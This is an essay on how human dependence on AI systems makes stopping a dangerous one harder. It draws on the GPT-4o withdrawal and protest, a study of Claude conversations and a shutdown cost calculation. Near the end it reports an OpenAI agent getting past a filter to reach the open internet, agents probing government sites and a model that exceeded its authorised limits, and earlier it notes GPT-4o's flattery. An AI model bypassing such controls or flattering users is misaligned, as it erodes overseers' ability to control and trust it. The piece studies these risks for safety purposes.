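OpenAI removed its language model GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. Many of its users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. It did not permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

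### From removal to retirement

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users whose working routines broke overnight. Goldman's (2025) *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* reports that others had used the older models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. Accounts differ on how fast OpenAI reversed course. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts it at under 24 hours, while Platformer dates the announcement to the Sunday, three days after the launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He also called suddenly removing models that users depended on for their work a mistake.

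*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that in late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI had therefore restored GPT-4o but limited its use in the conversations that many of its defenders valued most.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Users got 15 days' notice, although Altman, according to VentureBeat, had promised plenty of notice if the model ever left again. OpenAI said that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over style, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Decoder points out that this could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. The percentage is also a poor measure of what non-paying users would have chosen, since OpenAI had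 restored the model only for subscribers. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, but this time OpenAI did not back down. Programmers could still use an older version of GPT-4o, from November 2024, through OpenAI's developer interface.

GPT-4o became hard to withdraw because users petitioned to keep it and OpenAI had subscriptions to lose. This did not require the model to want anything, but its training still mattered because it produced the manner that people became attached to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. A company that keeps its most popular models will tend to end up with ones that users defend, even if nobody planned it.

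The case is weaker evidence about dangerous systems, because OpenAI presented both removals mainly as product decisions. An OpenAI employee wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon, but this was one person's remark and was later deleted. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have restored a model that it believed could cause a catastrophe.

### Can attachment stand in for institutional reliance?

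The protesters' posts give some idea of what they had lost. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work and 27 percent described a personal attachment. Nearly half of those describing dependence for work also expressed attachment. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37 percent appealed to trust or a continuing relationship and 28 percent to the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 11 percent mentioned personalised support or a history of working together.

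Neither sample represents ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, all on X and all using the protest's hashtag. People also exaggerate when they want a company to reverse a decision. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts into categories, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

Most of these people did not depend on GPT-4o for their work in the sense used here, because GPT-5 was available the same day and could do most of the same tasks. Companionship is a harder case. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A more capable model is not a fallback for someone who wants the company of one particular character.

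Staff at a hospital or benefit office are rarely attached to their software, but patients or claimants suffer when it stops and may have nowhere else to go. Managers can plan a replacement over months, which a grieving user cannot do, but in an emergency they would have a better reason than affection to keep the system running. The attachment to GPT-4o is therefore a fair guide to how pressure from users can reverse a decision, but we can learn little from it about how strong that pressure would be if lives depended on the system.

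The US Defense Department is a closer example of institutional reliance. It kept Claude running for a time even while treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk, though it may have done so only out of caution.

### Reliance in Claude conversations

Posts on X come from people upset enough to protest. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, January 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, looked at ordinary use instead. Douglas and Duvenaud had also worked on "Gradual Disempowerment". The study examined about 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website, leaving out purely technical exchanges such as help with code. Claude models rated the conversations so that researchers did not have to read people's private messages.

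The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, such as one in which a user asks Claude to write a difficult message to a partner and then sends it word for word. They also rated four conditions that might make such distortion more likely, including attachment to Claude and reliance on it.

| What the researchers rated as severe | Approximate rate |
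|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Attachment to Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance on Claude or dependency | 1 in 2,500 |

Severe reliance was thus rare, at about 600 conversations in the whole sample. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so a rare pattern can still affect many of them. Distortion was more likely where attachment or reliance was stronger, and it seemed to become more common over the year before the study. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. The higher ratings fit GPT-4o's history, since a company that trains its models on users' approval could strengthen the habits that later make a model hard to withdraw.

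The study measured only the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did afterwards. A transcript also cannot show whether a user who relied heavily on Claude had a friend, a doctor or another chatbot to turn to. The study covered only individuals on a consumer website, so it would miss an office whose software calls Claude thousands of times a day.

### Why dependence makes stopping more expensive

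Gradual disempowerment is one way for dependence to become an existential risk. Dependence could also contribute to a more familiar kind of catastrophe. If an AI system turned out to be dangerous, people who could not manage without it would be slower to switch it off.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets out this argument as part of a longer answer to the idea that people can always pull the plug. An organisation may have the legal authority to stop a system, and physical access to the machines, but no workable way of doing the job without it. It can then still stop the system, but has lost most of its willingness to do so. The paper lists dependence as one of six things that affect whether people can intervene, without saying how much each one matters. The others are finding the process causing harm, observing what it does, having someone with authority to act, being able to isolate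 the right components, and having an independent fallback.

A simple calculation shows how dependence changes the decision. Suppose leaving a dangerous system running would do harm *H*, shutting it down would do harm *S*, and the official in charge thinks the system is dangerous with probability *p*. Shutting it down is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *S*, that is, if *p* is greater than *S*/*H*.

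Suppose *H* is 1,000. While the office still has its old staff, a shutdown does 20 units of harm, so the official should act on any warning with more than a 2 percent chance of being right. After the staff have left, a shutdown does 300 units of harm and the threshold rises to 30 percent. Given a warning with a 10 percent chance of being right, the official would have shut the system down before the staff left, but not after. This happens even though the official is no more careless and the system has done nothing to protect itself.

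This argument is harder to apply to extinction. If *H* is the loss of all humanity's prospects, *S*/*H* is tiny however dependent the office has become, so an official who took the danger seriously should still switch the system off. The argument works only if people discount the danger or don't believe in it, which is easy to imagine. A shutdown would immediately harm patients or pensioners whom the official could name, while experts would probably disagree about the catastrophe, as Carlsmith and Thorstad do now. Most warnings might also be false. If each had a 1 percent chance of being right, an official who obeyed all of them would disrupt the service needlessly about 99 times in 100, and might well stop obeying before a correct warning came.

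Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe a process that would make matters worse. Institutions adopt AI decision-makers because they seem more efficient. The systems' work then becomes too difficult for people to check, so institutions use AI to check it too. Eventually AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and nobody can oversee them. In the calculation, *S* rises because people need the system, and *p* stays low because they can no longer see what is wrong with it. Bernardi and colleagues offer this as an illustration, without saying how likely it is.

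In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that relying on machines could erode human abilities over generations, which he calls enfeeblement. Each generation has had to learn how to run civilisation from the one before, or the knowledge would have died out. If machines can hold the knowledge and do the work, people lose the main practical reason to learn. An office can rehire staff who left last year, but after a generation there may be no trained people left to hire, so a shutdown might become more disruptive over decades.

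Russell thinks the remedy for enfeeblement is mostly cultural. His technical proposal addresses a separate problem, that machines might resist being switched off. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people want, because they would then have a reason to let people switch them off. Even if this worked, a hospital that relied on a machine would still be reluctant to switch it off.

### A contributing cause

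Dependence on AI could raise the risk of existential catastrophe by making people less likely to shut down a dangerous system, but the ordinary worry about dependence does not rely on this argument. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a system capable of causing a catastrophe arises. If people would fail to stop it one time in five, the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent. If dependence makes them fail two times in five, the chance doubles to 2 percent. These figures are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on them. Someone who thinks such a system has no chance of arising will conclude that dependence adds nothing to existential risk, but a hospital that relies on AI to read scans will still be unable to read them during an outage.

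Causal independence therefore looks hard to defend, at least for systems that are both powerful and deeply embedded. It holds up much better for small systems, such as a phone menu that answers questions about Medicare cards, which will never threaten humanity however much people rely on it. The link between dependence and existential risk is strongest where one general-purpose model does many jobs, because stopping the model to deal with a danger in one job would interrupt all the others.

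### What OpenAI stopped in September 2026

OpenAI's conduct is evidence that developers can still stop. On 20 September 2026 an AI agent in one of its training runs got past a filter meant to keep it off the open internet and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reports that OpenAI ended the run. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press connects the pause with earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

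The pause, as worded, did not cover OpenAI's less capable models or answers a model gives without using tools. Newspapers mostly described it as a pause in training.

The pause is a counterexample to the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop, since OpenAI gave up time and probably money in a crowded market. But training runs and unreleased models are the easiest things to stop, because hardly anyone outside the company relies on them yet. No hospital depended on GPT-6.1 Astra, for example. Similarly, in April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, before many people could have come to rely on it. But when OpenAI removed GPT-4o itself, which people had used for over a year, it reversed the decision within days.

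Two decisions by one company don't establish a rule, and OpenAI made them for different reasons. It acted on a safety problem in September and on a product plan in August 2025, and it might have kept to its August decision despite the #keep4o protest if safety had been at stake. Still, the comparison suggests that a system is easiest to stop before anyone has reorganised their work around it, which makes tests that find a problem before release more useful.

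### Which remedies serve both worries?

Some measures both protect people when they lose a useful system and make a dangerous one easier to stop, while others help with one problem and make the other worse.

| Measure | If a useful system is lost | If people need to stop a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| A fallback that doesn't share the system's software | Keeps the service going | Makes stopping cheaper |
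| Regular work without AI | Keeps staff able to take over | Helps staff notice that something is wrong |
| Rehearsed shutdowns | Reveal which tasks would fail | Reveal whether the off switch works and who may use it |
| Extra copies of the same system | Help if one machine breaks | Leave more machines to find and stop |
| Long notice before withdrawal | Gives users time to move | Delays an emergency stop unless there is an exception |
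| Research on alignment | Does little while the system is unavailable | Aims to prevent the danger or the machine's resistance |

The rows on extra copies and long notice show that not every kind of resilience is good for safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that extra copies, which keep a service running, can also keep a harmful process running. Platformer proposed that companies give users at least several months' notice before withdrawing a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. The exception is sensible, but users can cope with a sudden withdrawal only if they have a fallback that works without months of preparation.

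Alignment research is the clearest example of why dependence and existential risk need separate remedies. A better aligned model might make fewer of the mistakes that hurt people now, for example by admitting when it isn't sure, but it would still be useless in a power cut. Conversely, rehearsing a shutdown gives little protection against a system that hides what it is doing or has copied itself elsewhere. A government that believed in both dangers would need a programme for each.

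Bernardi and colleagues think that people who work on the risks of modest AI systems mostly try to help society cope with them, whereas people who work on more advanced systems mostly try to change what developers build and release. They want much more work on helping society cope with advanced AI too, because they expect controlling developers to get harder as more of them can afford to build it. Their proposals include limits on automated decisions in high-stakes work until the systems have proved trustworthy, protection for whistleblowers, and shared reporting of incidents. All of these would help a benefits claimant, whether or not any AI system ever sought power.

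### The case for working together

Several philosophers and policy researchers have argued that people who worry about present harms and those who worry about catastrophe should cooperate more. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the division between the two groups is a mistake. Some current problems will become more serious, and decisions made now about research and regulation will affect how later problems are handled. A hospital's choice about whether to keep its specialists is one such decision.

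In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, whose work on algocracy came up in the Dutch case, make a more modest proposal. They expect people to go on disagreeing about how likely each risk is, but want them to keep that disagreement separate from the politics of whose risk gets attention. Otherwise, they warn, both short- and long-term risks could go unmanaged.

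Critics doubt that the partnership would be equal. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers rather than the harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. In their view, responsibility belongs to the people who build and deploy the systems, and talk of powerful digital minds obscures this. Someone who agrees with them could accept every fallback in the table but refuse to defend them as protection against takeover, because doing so would give people with other priorities influence over the agenda.

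This is a fair worry about who sets priorities, but a weaker objection to particular measures. A nurses' union and an alignment researcher can both support a rehearsed shutdown for different reasons. They would probably disagree about the details, since the union would want the rehearsal to cover the tasks that matter most to patients, and the researcher would want it to cover the most capable system, even if that system only drafts letters.

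Large companies have said little in public about either concern. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies for the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository. Forty-one companies acknowledged discrimination, but only 6 acknowledged overreliance and unsafe use, 4 loss of human agency, and 2 misalignment. Thirty-two acknowledged no AI risk.

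A company's disclosures don't show how well it has prepared for a risk, since it may acknowledge the risk and do nothing, or have good backups it never mentions. Saeri and colleagues also looked for measures against AI risks, and 71 of the 100 companies reported at least one. But the companies rarely gave enough detail to connect a measure with a particular risk, so we can't tell how many are acting on overreliance. The sample included only listed companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic are missing.

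These numbers give little support to the idea that fear of misaligned machines is crowding out concern about reliance, since large companies say almost nothing publicly about either. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks and say which measures address each one. As a precedent, they cite British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to European ones after the UK made them publish the figures. For dependence on AI, companies could usefully report when they last ran an essential service with the AI switched off, and how long they kept it running.
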